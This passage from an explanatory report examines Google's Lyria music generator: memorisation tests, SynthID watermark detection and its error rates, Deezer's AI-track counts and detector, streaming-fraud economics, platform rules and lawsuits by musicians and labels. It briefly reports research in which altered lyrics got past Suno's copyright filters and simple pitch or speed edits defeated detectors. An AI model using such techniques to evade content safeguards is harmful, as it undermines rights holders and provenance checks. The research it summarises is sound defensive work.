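Lyria's training data most likely included such previews. Deduplication might not help, because it removes repeated recordings but not a phrase that occurs in thousands of different ones. Tech-ish acknowledges that the previews could have come from a licensed supplier or from videos, so they don't prove that Google trained on music without permission. The site also doesn't report how many songs it generated in total, so readers can't estimate how common the problem is. A memorised sales message also doesn't show that Lyria can reproduce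 a whole song.

Developers of other models have tested for memorisation more carefully:

- **Stable Audio Open:** Stability AI's researchers generated music from 11,000 random training prompts, and from prompts for recordings that appeared more than once. They used software to find the 50 results closest to the training data and listened to them. They found no copies.
- **YuE:** *YuE* (2025), which presents an open song model, compares 1,200 training songs with 1,200 generated ones. The developers gave the model the original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio, which should make copying likelier. The pairs were still much less alike than known cover versions are.
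- **MusicGen:** Meta's own researchers found both exact and partial copies of training music, according to *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024).

Later research makes the YuE result less reassuring. *Ghost in the Encoder* describes how Roh and colleagues got the same model to replicate songs by giving it their exact lyrics, and found that altered lyrics could get past Suno's filters. A model can therefore do well on a broad test and still have memorised some songs, and blocking copyrighted lyrics in prompts is useful but incomplete protection.

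Google's researchers ran such a test on MusicLM, and *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) notes that they held the model back partly because it might replicate existing work. Publishing the same analysis for Lyria 3 would be far more informative than stating that filters exist.

### How SynthID marks a song

Google first used SynthID on audio with the original Lyria in November 2023. Google DeepMind described the method at the time in three steps:

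1. The software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment.
2. It adds a faint pattern to the picture.
3. It converts the picture back into sound, keeping the pattern too quiet for people to notice.

Because the watermark is part of the music itself, it remains even if someone deletes the file's metadata, such as the title. Google had marked 60,000 years of audio by May 2026, according to PPC Land, though that figure probably includes speech as well as music.

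A detector looks for the pattern and typically produces a score, which has to pass a threshold to count as a detection. A high threshold misses more marked tracks. A low one raises more false alarms, in which the detector reports a mark in audio that has none. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) illustrates the trade-off by comparing its own watermark, DeltaMark, with two existing ones:

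| Watermark | Unaltered audio: marks found | Unaltered audio: false alarms | After one type of distortion: marks found | After one type of distortion: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaMark | 100% | 1.1% | 99.7% | 15.1% |
| AudioSeal | 100% | 0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| WavMark | 100% | 0% | 6.6% | 0% |

DeltaMark found almost every mark in the distorted audio, but it gave a false alarm for about one unmarked clip in seven. The other two gave no false alarms but missed about half the marks or more.

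When few tracks carry a watermark, even a low rate of false alarms can make most detections wrong. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) found that the detector for Perth, another audio watermark, flagged 4.3% of unmarked clips. If 100 of 10,000 clips carried the mark, that rate would produce about 426 false alarms. Even if the detector found all 100 marked clips, about four in five of its detections would be wrong.

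Google does not appear to have published how often SynthID misses a watermark in music or how often it detects one that isn't there. The false alarm rate would matter more to someone accused of passing off an AI song as their own.

### How can a member of the public check a file?

Anyone with a personal Google account, and some people with work accounts, can check a song in the Gemini app. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives the steps:

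1. Sign in to Gemini and choose "Add files".
2. Upload one audio file, no larger than 100 MB and shorter than an hour.
3. Ask a question such as "Is this AI-generated?"

Each user can make about ten audio checks in any 24 hours, covering up to three hours of sound in total. A three-minute song fits easily within the size limit, even as a WAV file.

Google says Gemini checks for SynthID but also uses "its own reasoning" to respond. A reported watermark match is much better evidence than a general judgment that a song sounds artificial.

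A positive result means Google's AI made or edited all or part of the file, so a human recording with one generated passage could test positive. *SynthID Detector*, Google's 2025 introduction to a separate checking website, says the site can highlight the parts most likely to carry the mark.

A negative result is harder to interpret. Google's help page says it means that Google's AI did not create or edit the content, but also warns that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations. It is safer to conclude only that Gemini found no mark. The result can also be unclear, for instance when the content is too simple to hold a watermark or the AI changed too little of it.

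Google first tested the SynthID Detector site with journalists and other media professionals. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, Google is now opening the site to everyone, and people can also check files through Search and Chrome.

### How well does the mark survive?

Google says SynthID's mark is robust and usually survives compression and other changes. Independent research on other audio watermarks makes this plausible for everyday handling. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* reports that WavMark's hidden message remained fully readable after MP3 conversion and that AudioSeal's was at least 99.7% accurate across six audio formats. Perth's detector did worse, finding only 83% of marks after MP3 conversion in the hardest group of clips.

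Deliberate or unusual changes are a bigger problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey that tested many audio watermarks, found that all of them had a weakness someone could exploit without making the audio sound much worse. In *CRAW* (2026), five existing watermarks scored below 0.15 on a detection scale from 0 to 1 after one kind of AI processing. The researchers' new watermark scored 0.97, so the weakness may be fixable, although developers tend to test their methods on the problems they designed them to solve.

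None of these results is for SynthID, which may be stronger or weaker than the watermarks tested. The research still suggests that SynthID should work well on a song that someone downloads and shares normally, and less reliably on one altered to hide its origin.

### What can't the watermark tell people?

SynthID can identify only the output of companies that use it, though more are adopting it. OpenAI added the watermark to supported audio on 31 July 2026 and lets the public check files with its own tool. ElevenLabs has also adopted SynthID. Google DeepMind lists NVIDIA and Kakao as partners as well, with Apple to follow, but not Suno or Udio. A check would find no watermark in a song from a service that doesn't use SynthID, just as it would find none in a human recording.

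Other companies' use of SynthID also makes Google's detection tools slightly confusing. The SynthID Detector site recognises marks from Google's partners, but Gemini recognises only content from Google's own AI, according to its help page. The site could therefore detect a mark in an OpenAI track that the Gemini app would not recognise.

The watermark also contains no information about which recordings Google used for training, or whether a song copies one of them. Loevy & Loevy make this point in the complaint. They also argue that listeners can't hear SynthID and need Google's tools to find it, so realistic AI songs circulate beside human ones without any visible sign of where they came from.

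Google says publicly that anyone can upload a file and ask about its origin. In court, Google argued that federal copyright law overrides the Illinois law behind the claim that songs carry no visible sign of their origin. It did not use SynthID to answer that claim.

People now have more ways to check whether Lyria made a song than they did when the musicians sued in March. But these checks help only those who already suspect a song and have a copy of the file. Someone who hears a Lyria song in a playlist usually has no reason to check and no file to upload. They would learn its origin only from a label in the player, which depends on the streaming service and any detector it uses.

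## How many AI-made tracks reach streaming services, and how many come from Lyria?

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, about half of its uploads. It does not report how many come from Lyria. The trend in its counts suggests that Lyria's share is small, although Deezer's detector may miss some Lyria tracks.

### Deezer's count

Deezer has scanned incoming music for AI-generated tracks since January 2025 and publishes a new count every few months.

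| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | – | 18% | – |
| June 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% at its peak | roughly 90,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | roughly 90,000 |

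Deezer published the figures for November 2025 (Deezer, 2025), April 2026 (*AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and June 2026 (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026). News outlets reported three others. The April 2025 share comes from The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026), the June 2025 figure from We Rave You's *Deezer says 44% of its daily uploads are now AI-generated* (2026), and the January 2026 figure from Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*. The latest count comes from Deezer's 13 October announcement, *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

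When Google released Lyria 3 Pro on 25 March 2026, Deezer's most recent figure was 60,000 AI-made tracks a day. Less than four weeks later, Deezer reported 75,000, so the number at launch was probably closer to 75,000 than to 60,000.

The last column is a rough estimate because Deezer rounds its figures. By that estimate, uploads of other music have stayed at around 90,000 a day for most of the period, so AI tracks have mostly added to human music rather than replaced it.

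One of Deezer's totals is hard to reconcile with these daily counts. Deezer detected 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026. That leaves about 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026, or 118,000 a day. Deezer does not explain the difference, but it may have scanned older parts of its catalogue as well as new uploads.

Other large services probably receive many of the same tracks, since distributors usually send music to several services at once. The nearest figure from Spotify is in *Fighting Impersonation, Spam, and Deception*, which reports that the company removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 12 months. That total covers all spam, so it is not a count of AI music.

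### How much of it do people hear?

AI tracks made up about 0.5% of all streams on Deezer in November 2025, and between 1% and 3% in its 2026 reports. Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of streams across its whole catalogue.

If 85% of the streams of AI tracks are fraudulent, genuine listening to them is about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. The same figures suggest that AI tracks account for at most about a third of the fraud on Deezer (0.85 × 3% = 2.55% of all streams, out of the 8% that are fraudulent). These are rough estimates because the fraud rates are for 2025 and the 1–3% share is from 2026.

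Deezer's fraud figure refers to streams, but some news coverage applies it to uploads. The Next Web, for example, described most uploaded AI music as fraud in a headline. But Deezer reports that most of the AI tracks it receives are never played, so they can't have earned money from fake streams.

Deezer also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which reduces how often people hear them. People could be hearing more of them on services without this rule, but the available evidence suggests demand is low there too. In September 2025, Spotify's Sam Duboff described wholly AI-made tracks as "a small percentage of streams", according to The Local's *Sweden's Spotify introduces transparency measures to tackle AI abuse* (2025). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that listening has not risen in line with uploads, and that the data company Luminate found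 declining interest in AI music in a survey.

### How does Deezer detect AI music?

Deezer's detector looks for faint traces that a generator leaves in the sound. A generator's decoder expands compressed data into tens of thousands of samples for each second of audio. Many decoders do this with deconvolution layers, which insert zeros between the numbers they receive and then smooth the result.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), a study of this method, proves that the inserted zeros create copies of the signal's frequency spectrum. The strong component at 0 Hz then reappears as a row of small peaks at these frequencies:

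f = n × fₛ, for n = 0, 1, 2, … up to k/2

Here fₛ is the number of values entering the layer per second, and k is the factor by which the layer expands them. If 1,000 values per second enter a layer that expands them eightfold, the peaks fall at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 Hz. Consecutive layers produce a more complicated pattern.

The pattern depends on the network's design, not its training data, so a ballad and a techno track from the same model have peaks in the same places. This also lets Deezer tell which model made a track.

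*Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the process. The software averages a track's spectrum over time, subtracts a smooth baseline to leave only the peaks, and passes them to a simple classifier. Deezer has applied for patents on two detection methods, so the tool it uses on uploads may do more.

Deezer claims its tool misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At current volumes, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 10 human tracks a day. These rates probably apply only to generators that Deezer has prepared the tool to recognise.

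### Would it recognise a Lyria song?

Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion as examples of the generators its detector covers, but not Lyria. Riffusion's founders later created ProducerAI, which is now called Flow Music and runs on Lyria. A detector trained only on output from Riffusion's older models could miss Lyria's, because a new decoder may leave its peaks in different places.

Deezer can extend its detection tool to almost any generator if it has sample tracks, and it could buy thousands of Lyria songs cheaply through Google's API. It also says the tool can increasingly detect tracks from generators it has no samples from. Deezer may therefore already detect Lyria tracks, but it has not published a detection rate for them.

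*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant test, compared 11 detectors on music from ten generators. The detectors included Deezer's published research detector, and the generators included Lyria RealTime, Google's streaming model.

| Deezer's research detector | AI tracks missed |
|---|---|
| All ten generators, after training on all of them | 2.8% |
| Lyria RealTime, after training on all ten | 15.6% |
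| Lyria RealTime, after training on the other nine | 97.3% |

Lyria RealTime was the hardest of the ten for this detector even after training. Liu and colleagues didn't test Deezer's own service or Lyria 3 Pro, so their results don't show how well that service would do on Lyria 3 Pro. Lyria 3 also generates audio by a different method. But the last row shows how badly a detector of this type can fail on an unfamiliar model.

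A different kind of detector in the same study flagged every Lyria RealTime clip as AI, even though it hadn't been trained on any. But it also flagged 72% of a separate set of older human recordings, compared with under 6% for Deezer's detector. A streaming service would find that many false positives unacceptable.

Simple edits can also hide AI music. When Liu and colleagues changed the pitch and speed of AI tracks, Deezer's research detector missed 93.6% of them because the changes moved the peaks. *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025) found a similar weakness in an earlier detector, which seemed to classify anything unfamiliar as real.

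Dugelay and colleagues have partly solved this problem. They plot the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where changing a track's speed shifts the whole pattern sideways without changing its shape. Their detector searches for the pattern at every position. It remained nearly perfect on speed-altered songs, but they trained and tested it on Suno and Udio, not Lyria.

Most of these errors would make Deezer's count too low. The count also leaves out most AI-assisted music, such as a human recording with a generated bass line.

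### Can listeners tell the difference?

In October 2025, the polling company Ipsos, working for Deezer, played two AI-generated tracks and one human-made track to 9,000 adults in eight countries. According to Deezer, 97% of them failed to identify the tracks correctly.

Deezer does not define failure, which probably means getting at least one of the three wrong. Someone guessing at random would then pass 12.5% of the time (½ × ½ × ½), so a 3% pass rate is much worse than chance. Many participants must have made the same mistake, such as taking one very convincing AI song for a human recording.

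The test is good evidence that some AI songs can fool most people, but three tracks are too few to show how often they do. Deezer does not name the generators, and the test took place before Google released Lyria 3. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it benefits from the finding that people need help recognizing AI songs.

In a second Deezer and Ipsos survey, published in November 2026, 74% of music streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer compared this with the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October, and found at least one AI track in nearly 57% of those libraries.

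The two figures describe different groups of people, so they are only loosely comparable. The 57% is also less dramatic than it sounds, because AI music can reach most listeners while remaining a tiny part of what they play. If only one track in 1,000 were AI-made, a random library of 840 songs would still have a 57% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.999⁸⁴⁰ = 0.57).

### Why upload songs that nobody plays?

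Generating and uploading a song costs very little, so a person can release thousands in the hope that a few earn money. Some uploaders look for real listeners, while others use software to fake plays by streaming their songs repeatedly.

This works because many services put part of their revenue into a shared pool and divide it by streams:

payment = pool × (your streams ÷ all streams)

Suppose a pool of $1 million covers 250 million genuine streams, so each stream earns $0.004. If a fraudster adds 2.5 million fake streams, the fraudster receives about $9,900 and everyone else's payments fall by about 1%.

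AI helps fraudsters avoid detection by giving them enough songs to spread their fake plays across. A single unknown song with 2.5 million plays would look suspicious, but 1,000 plays on each of 2,500 songs would attract less attention. Before music generators, someone had to write, buy or steal all those songs. The law firm Venable (2026) describes a 2026 case in which a North Carolina musician admitted to streaming fraud that relied on several hundred thousand AI-made songs.

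Deezer removes fraudulent streams from its royalty calculations. The fraudster then earns nothing from them, provided that Deezer catches them.

### How many streams would pay for a Lyria song?

Spotify does not pay a fixed amount per stream. This example assumes $0.004, which is a round number for illustration and not a published rate. At the API price of $0.08 per song, the uploader would recover the cost of generation after:

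$0.08 ÷ $0.004 = 20 streams

At $0.003 per stream, a song would need 27 streams to cover the cost of making it. But Spotify pays no recording royalties on a track until it reaches 1,000 streams in a year. At the assumed rate of $0.004 per stream, 1,000 streams are worth $4, or 50 times the cost of making the song.

The 1,000-stream minimum is therefore a much larger obstacle than the price of generation. To break even before paying a distributor, someone who made 1,000 songs for $80 would need 20 of them to reach 1,000 streams each. If all 1,000 songs had 900 streams each, the uploader would earn nothing from 900,000 streams.

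The minimum removes the reward for uploading huge numbers of songs that only a few people play. It is less effective against fraud, because someone with enough automated accounts can push each song past 1,000 plays.

### What do the services do with AI music?

Deezer has the most detailed rules. It labels albums that contain AI tracks and keeps those tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In July 2026, it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for streaming fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. It has also promised to add a setting before the end of the year that lets users exclude AI music from search results.

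Spotify relies more on disclosure. In 2025, it announced support for credits that specify where an artist used AI, such as in the vocals or instruments. It also planned to stop recommending tracks flagged by a new spam filter, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. In August 2026, it asked artists to disclose whether they are human or AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). Pickr's *Spotify adds AI labels on suspected artists* reports that the service also labels artists it suspects of being AI.

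As of May, Spotify still allowed AI music and paid for it on normal terms, according to *Spotify AI Music Policy* (2026), a guide from the music marketing company Dynamoi. Spotify does not allow unauthorised copies of artists' voices.

Apple Music uses voluntary tags for AI music, according to AInauten's *Deezer launches an AI music detector for other streaming services*. YouTube was taking steps to label AI content in August 2025, according to Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025), but YouTube's rules may have changed since. Bandcamp, where musicians sell directly to fans, banned AI-generated music in January 2026.

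Applied to a song made entirely with Lyria, these rules would probably work as follows:

| Service | Is the song allowed? | Would it have a label? | Could it earn money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | Yes, unless it is used for fraud or has no plays for six months | Yes, if the detector recognises it | Yes, from genuine streams, but without help from recommendations |
| Spotify | Yes | If the uploader discloses it or Spotify suspects an AI artist | Yes, after 1,000 streams in a year |
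| Apple Music | Probably | If the uploader or distributor adds a tag | Probably |
| YouTube | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Bandcamp | No | Not applicable | No |

YouTube is unlikely to ban Lyria songs, because its own Dream Track feature makes them. On Bandcamp, removal still depends on someone noticing that AI made the song. SynthID, Google's watermark, could help any of the services check for Lyria songs. But Deezer says its tool looks for traces that generators leave unintentionally, and doesn't mention watermarks.

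Fraudsters have a reason to leave off voluntary AI labels, so services that rely on disclosure need other ways to find fake streams. CMU (2026), a music industry news site, reports that Tidal goes further than most services by not letting AI-generated music earn money. CMU calls the industry's mix of rules "very confusing".

### How large is Lyria's share?

Several facts suggest that many Lyria songs will be uploaded to streaming services. The Next Web reports that every Gemini user can now make songs with Lyria 3.5, and the API is cheap enough for mass production. The songs can last up to three minutes, which is long enough to release, unlike the 30-second tracks of February. Flow Music also has a partnership with the distributor Believe.

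Many people probably use Gemini to make songs they never release, such as the birthday songs and jokes for friends that Google's templates encourage. Suno and Udio are better known for making full songs, and Suno's newest models beat Lyria in blind listening tests.

The Gemini app's daily limits are a weaker reason to expect Lyria's share to be small. To supply 1% of the AI tracks that reach Deezer, Lyria users would have to upload 900 songs a day. Under the limits listed in May, 180 free accounts could generate that many daily, and the API would charge $72 for them.

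Deezer was receiving 60,000 AI tracks a day in January 2026, before Lyria 3 existed. That number had grown by about 4,200 a month over the previous year. At that rate, Deezer would have received about 81,000 a day in June. It actually received 90,000, so the excess was about 9,000 a day, or 10% of the total. Lyria could account for some of the excess, but so could Suno's growth or other causes.

The number then appeared to stop rising. Deezer's October figure was about the same as June's, even though Lyria 3.5 had reached all Gemini users on 4 September. However, Deezer may have reused its summer figure in October.

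Any Lyria songs that Deezer's detector missed would be counted among the other uploads, which did not clearly rise after March either. The rounding in Deezer's figures could hide a few thousand Lyria tracks a day, but tens of thousands would probably be visible in one count or the other, unless uploads from other sources fell at the same time.

Lyria therefore probably makes no more than several thousand of the tracks that reach Deezer each day. Deezer's detector can identify which model made a track, so if it covers Lyria, Deezer could replace this estimate with an actual count.

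## How did musicians, labels and trade bodies respond?

Few people in the music industry appear to have responded publicly to Lyria 3 Pro itself. The main trade-press report from the launch, Music Business Worldwide's *Watch out Epidemic Sound*, compares the model with Epidemic Sound, a supplier of royalty-free background music. It quotes only one musician, François K, who was working with Google, and includes no reaction from a label, union or trade body.

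Most of the other responses in 2026 concerned the original Lyria 3 or different companies:

| Date in 2026 | Response | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Artist representatives publish an open letter, "Say No to Suno" | Suno |
| 6 March | Independent musicians sue Google | Lyria 3 |
| Late March | The trade press compares Google's new model with background music services | Lyria 3 Pro |
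| 6 May | Believe and TuneCore offer Flow Music to their artists | Lyria 3 Pro |
| 5 June | The US musicians' union sues Universal and Warner | Licences for Suno and Udio |
| 20 July | Sony sues Udio for a second time | Udio |
| 18 September | Universal and Sony sue Suno for a second time | Suno, including its v6 models |

The open letter described in ArtistDirect's *AI Music Ecosystem Expands* (2026) appeared five days after Google added Lyria 3 to the Gemini app, but its title names only Suno, which was already the better-known music generator. Lyria 3 Pro came out 19 days after some musicians sued over Lyria 3 and was a version of the same product that made longer tracks, so its critics may have had little to add.

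### Musicians who worked with Google

Google gives musicians, producers and songwriters experimental tools through its Music AI Sandbox programme and collects their feedback. In the March launch post, Google says what it learned "helped shape the development of Lyria 3". It doesn't name any feature it added or changed on a musician's advice, so outsiders can't judge how much influence the participants had.

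The post gives two examples of professional use. One is Yung Spielburg, a Grammy-winning producer who used Lyria while composing and producing the score for *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a short film by Google DeepMind. This shows that a professional can use the model in film work, but it is weak evidence that composers would choose Lyria for an ordinary job, because Google made both the film and the model.

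The other example is a "soon-to-be-released" song by François K. Google gave no title or date, and it is unclear whether the song has come out. He describes using AI to refine his own ideas. Forsgren, who manages Flow Music, expects musicians to use that service in a similar way, perhaps to try a melody in another genre, build a new instrument or finish a set of lyrics. Google does not claim ownership of original content made with Flow Music.

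The partnership with Believe is the clearest industry support for Lyria 3 Pro, but its announcement does not mention paying artists or licensing their music for training. In September, Believe made a different kind of agreement with Suno that puts music from participating artists and labels into Suno's models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models*.

### What do independent musicians fear?

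The musicians suing Google fear that the company will take their customers. In Loevy + Loevy's *Independent Musicians Sue Google Over Creation and Distribution of AI Music*, the musicians' lawyer Ross Kimbarovsky accuses Google of launching "a competing product to 750 million people". That figure includes everyone who uses Gemini each month, whether or not they make music with it.

Kimbarovsky also argues that Google should need a licence to train a music generator on a song, because it would need one to use the song in an advertisement or film. This assumes that the law treats the two uses alike, which is the question in dispute. An advertisement plays the song to the public, while a model copies it during training and may never reproduce it.

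Most of these musicians had objected to AI music before Lyria 3 existed. Music Business Worldwide's *Indie artists sue Google, claiming it mined music from YouTube* reports that all of them except Sam Kogon had already sued Suno or Udio.

Musicians fear losing small commissions, and Google markets Lyria 3 Pro for similar work. It suggests using the model for vlogs, podcasts and tutorial videos, and offers businesses custom soundtracks for games. The model's longer songs can compete with music written for a whole podcast segment or game level, as well as for short advertisements.

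Companies that license background music face the same competition, but they can also sell AI music. Artlist, for example, offers Lyria 3 to its customers. If a customer switches to generated music, Artlist can keep the customer, but the composer whose track they would have chosen may earn nothing.

A distributor may not protect independent musicians from Google's licence argument. Many get their music onto YouTube's music app through a distributor with its own contract, but also upload their videos directly under the standard terms, as Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* explains.

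### Is there evidence of lost income?

The musicians' complaint predicts that they will lose income to Lyria but does not measure the losses, and no one else appears to have published a measurement.

The large sums in other AI music lawsuits do not measure losses either. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reports that damages in Universal and Sony's second suit against Suno could reach about $9 billion:

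60,202 recordings × $150,000 = $9.03 billion

The $150,000 is the most a US court can award per work in statutory damages for deliberate infringement, and the labels do not have to prove they lost that much. The publisher Round Hill Music says the damages it is seeking from Suno and a data company could exceed $1 billion, which is also a legal claim rather than a measured loss.

Deezer's figures allow a rough estimate of one kind of loss to musicians, the royalties that go to AI tracks. They suggest that genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. If royalties were proportional to streams, AI tracks would take about $1.50 to $4.50 of every $1,000 paid out. These figures cover all music generators, so Lyria's share would be smaller.

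A single successful AI-generated song can still earn a substantial amount. ArtistDirect reports that one released in Sweden in 2026 passed five million Spotify streams within weeks. At an assumed $0.004 per stream, it would have earned about $20,000 from the royalty pool shared with other musicians.

Neither calculation covers commissions, where the independent musicians expect much of the harm. A podcaster who generates a theme tune might otherwise have paid a composer $200 or used free music. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to compare composers' bookings and fees before and after the release, preferably alongside the same figures for similar work that AI had not affected.

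### What do unions and trade bodies want?

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the US musicians' union, represents many musicians who play on other artists' recordings. It wants its members to share in the money from AI licences. On 5 June 2026, it sued Universal and Warner in New York.

The case depends on a "new use" clause in the union's contract with the record companies. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Musicians' union sues UMG and Warner Music*, the AFM argues that:

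1. The clause requires payment when a company puts a recording to a new commercial use.
2. Licensing recordings to train AI models is a new use.
3. The labels received money for it but did not pay the musicians who played on the recordings.

The AFM also wants the court to make the labels disclose which recordings they licensed. Without that list, musicians cannot tell whether the labels owe them anything. The union later named two Warner companies, Warner Records and Atlantic, in an amended complaint on 24 July.

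Universal replied that its AI agreements ensure payment for "artists and songwriters". That phrase does not clearly cover a session violinist, who is usually neither the featured artist nor a writer of the song. Warner called the lawsuit "unproductive". Both companies objected that the AFM had sued while they were negotiating a new contract.

If Google licensed any recordings featuring AFM members through the "partner agreements" it cites for Lyria's training, those musicians could ask for payment on the same grounds.

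Featured artists have also questioned the labels' deals. In October 2025, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit group, asked how much of the money from Universal's settlement with Udio would reach artists and how artists would give consent. Later deals have resolved these questions only partly. On 10 September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced an agreement with ElevenLabs for a service that lets fans remix songs by "participating artists".

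Warner's agreement with Suno is less clear. Warner promised artists "full control" over the use of their identities and catalogues, according to the law firm CMS. But Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, told Music Business Worldwide that Warner had "figured out which music to hand over" for training. He added that rights holders decide how to distribute their share of Suno's revenue. Both accounts could be true if Warner asked its artists first, but the terms of the deal are secret.

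On 1 September, four artists, among them the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, sued Suno in a proposed class action. They allege that the company exploited their names and likenesses without permission.

Societies that collect royalties for songwriters have sued Suno in three countries. Koda sued in Denmark in November 2025, GEMA won in Germany on 31 July 2026, and SOCAN filed a claim in Canada on 2 September. The German court held Suno responsible for infringing outputs even when users had written complicated prompts, but Suno can appeal the ruling.

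The Next Web points out that Lyria 3.5's blocks on copyrighted lyrics and particular artists' voices closely match the problems in the GEMA case. But the ruling can't have prompted those blocks, because Lyria 3 Pro already had them.

### Why do labels sue some AI companies and license others?

Universal, Warner and Sony, the three major record companies, sued Suno and Udio in June 2024. The Recording Industry Association of America, the US labels' trade body, coordinated the cases. The companies have since taken different paths:

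| AI company | Universal | Warner | Sony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Settled and granted a licence, October 2025 | Settled and granted a licence, November 2025 | Still suing, with a second case since July 2026 |
| Suno | Still suing, with a second case since September 2026 | Settled and granted a licence, November 2025 | Still suing, with a second case since September 2026 |
| Klay Vision | Licence | Licence | Licence |
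| Google, over Lyria | No known lawsuit | No known lawsuit | No known lawsuit |

Angelo (2026) writes in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* that a licence turns an AI company from a lawsuit target into a paying customer. Warner also sold Songkick, its concert-listings service, to Suno as part of their deal. Universal and Sony had been negotiating with Suno too, but those talks reportedly stalled (Music Business Worldwide, *UMG and Sony seek to add 61,000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*).

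Universal also favours a "walled garden", in which users can play AI songs on the service that made them but cannot download or release them. Udio works this way. Suno allows a limited number of downloads each month, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has called for "open studios, not walled gardens". Lyria is closer to Suno's model, because Google's API returns each song as an ordinary audio file.

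The labels can also use licences as evidence of market harm, which counts against fair use. In the September complaint against Suno, Universal and Sony cite the company's deals with Warner, BMG and Believe to show that a market for AI licences exists. If other owners are paid for training, the labels can argue that they lose a fee when their own music is used without payment. Suno could answer that this argument is circular, because the labels lose a fee only if the law requires a licence.

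Like the independent musicians, the labels argue that AI songs compete with the music used to train the models. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* contrasts this argument with the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which the judge called the training "spectacularly" transformative because the chatbot's output did not resemble the books. A decision in the Suno case would strengthen one side in future licence negotiations.

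### The second lawsuits against Udio and Suno

Both second lawsuits followed the labels' inspection of training data. Sony found 30,117 of its recordings in Udio's data, according to *Sony Music sues Udio again, claiming infringement of 30,000 tracks* (Ross, 2026). Sony filed the new case on 20 July after a New York court refused to let it expand the first one, Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator* reports.

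Universal and Sony followed a similar route against Suno. PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports in *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) that their original complaint named only 560 recordings because Suno would not disclose what it had used. After seeing the data, they tried to add 61,026 works. Judge F. Dennis Saylor refused on 18 August but suggested a separate lawsuit, which they filed a month later over 60,202 recordings.

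By then, Suno had replaced its older models. It released v6 on 9 September and said it had trained the new models "entirely from scratch", without data from Universal or Sony. The training material included licensed music and data from Suno's users.

The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, in which developers train a new model to reproduce what an older one has learned. They say the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into those models' songs, and finally into v6.

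Suno describes the user data it trained on more narrowly, as users' preferences and not audio they uploaded. The service makes two versions of each song and learns from which one the user prefers. Training on preferences can teach a model what people like without making it copy a particular song. However, users formed at least some of those preferences by comparing songs from the disputed models, so Suno's description does not fully answer the labels' objection.

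In its answer on 20 October, Suno admitted that it had trained its models on millions of recordings and had taken training audio from YouTube with the download tool YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). Suno argues that the training was fair use. It also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, which means using their copyrights to gain more control over the market than the law allows.

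In November, other groups, which own music rights to tracks by Elvis Presley and Eminem, filed new cases against Suno, according to *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement* (Chen, 2026).

If a court accepts the labels' argument about v6, a developer may not be able to solve a copyright problem just by training its next model on licensed music. This could affect Google only if an earlier Lyria model infringed copyright and a later one learned from its output, and no one has established either.

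### Why has no major label sued Google?

As of early December 2026, no major label is known to have sued Google over Lyria, and none appears to have explained why. Any explanation therefore has to be inferred from how the labels have behaved elsewhere.

Google's size is unlikely to be the whole reason. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) reports that publishing units of Sony Music and Warner Music sued Anthropic, another large AI company, on 28 August.

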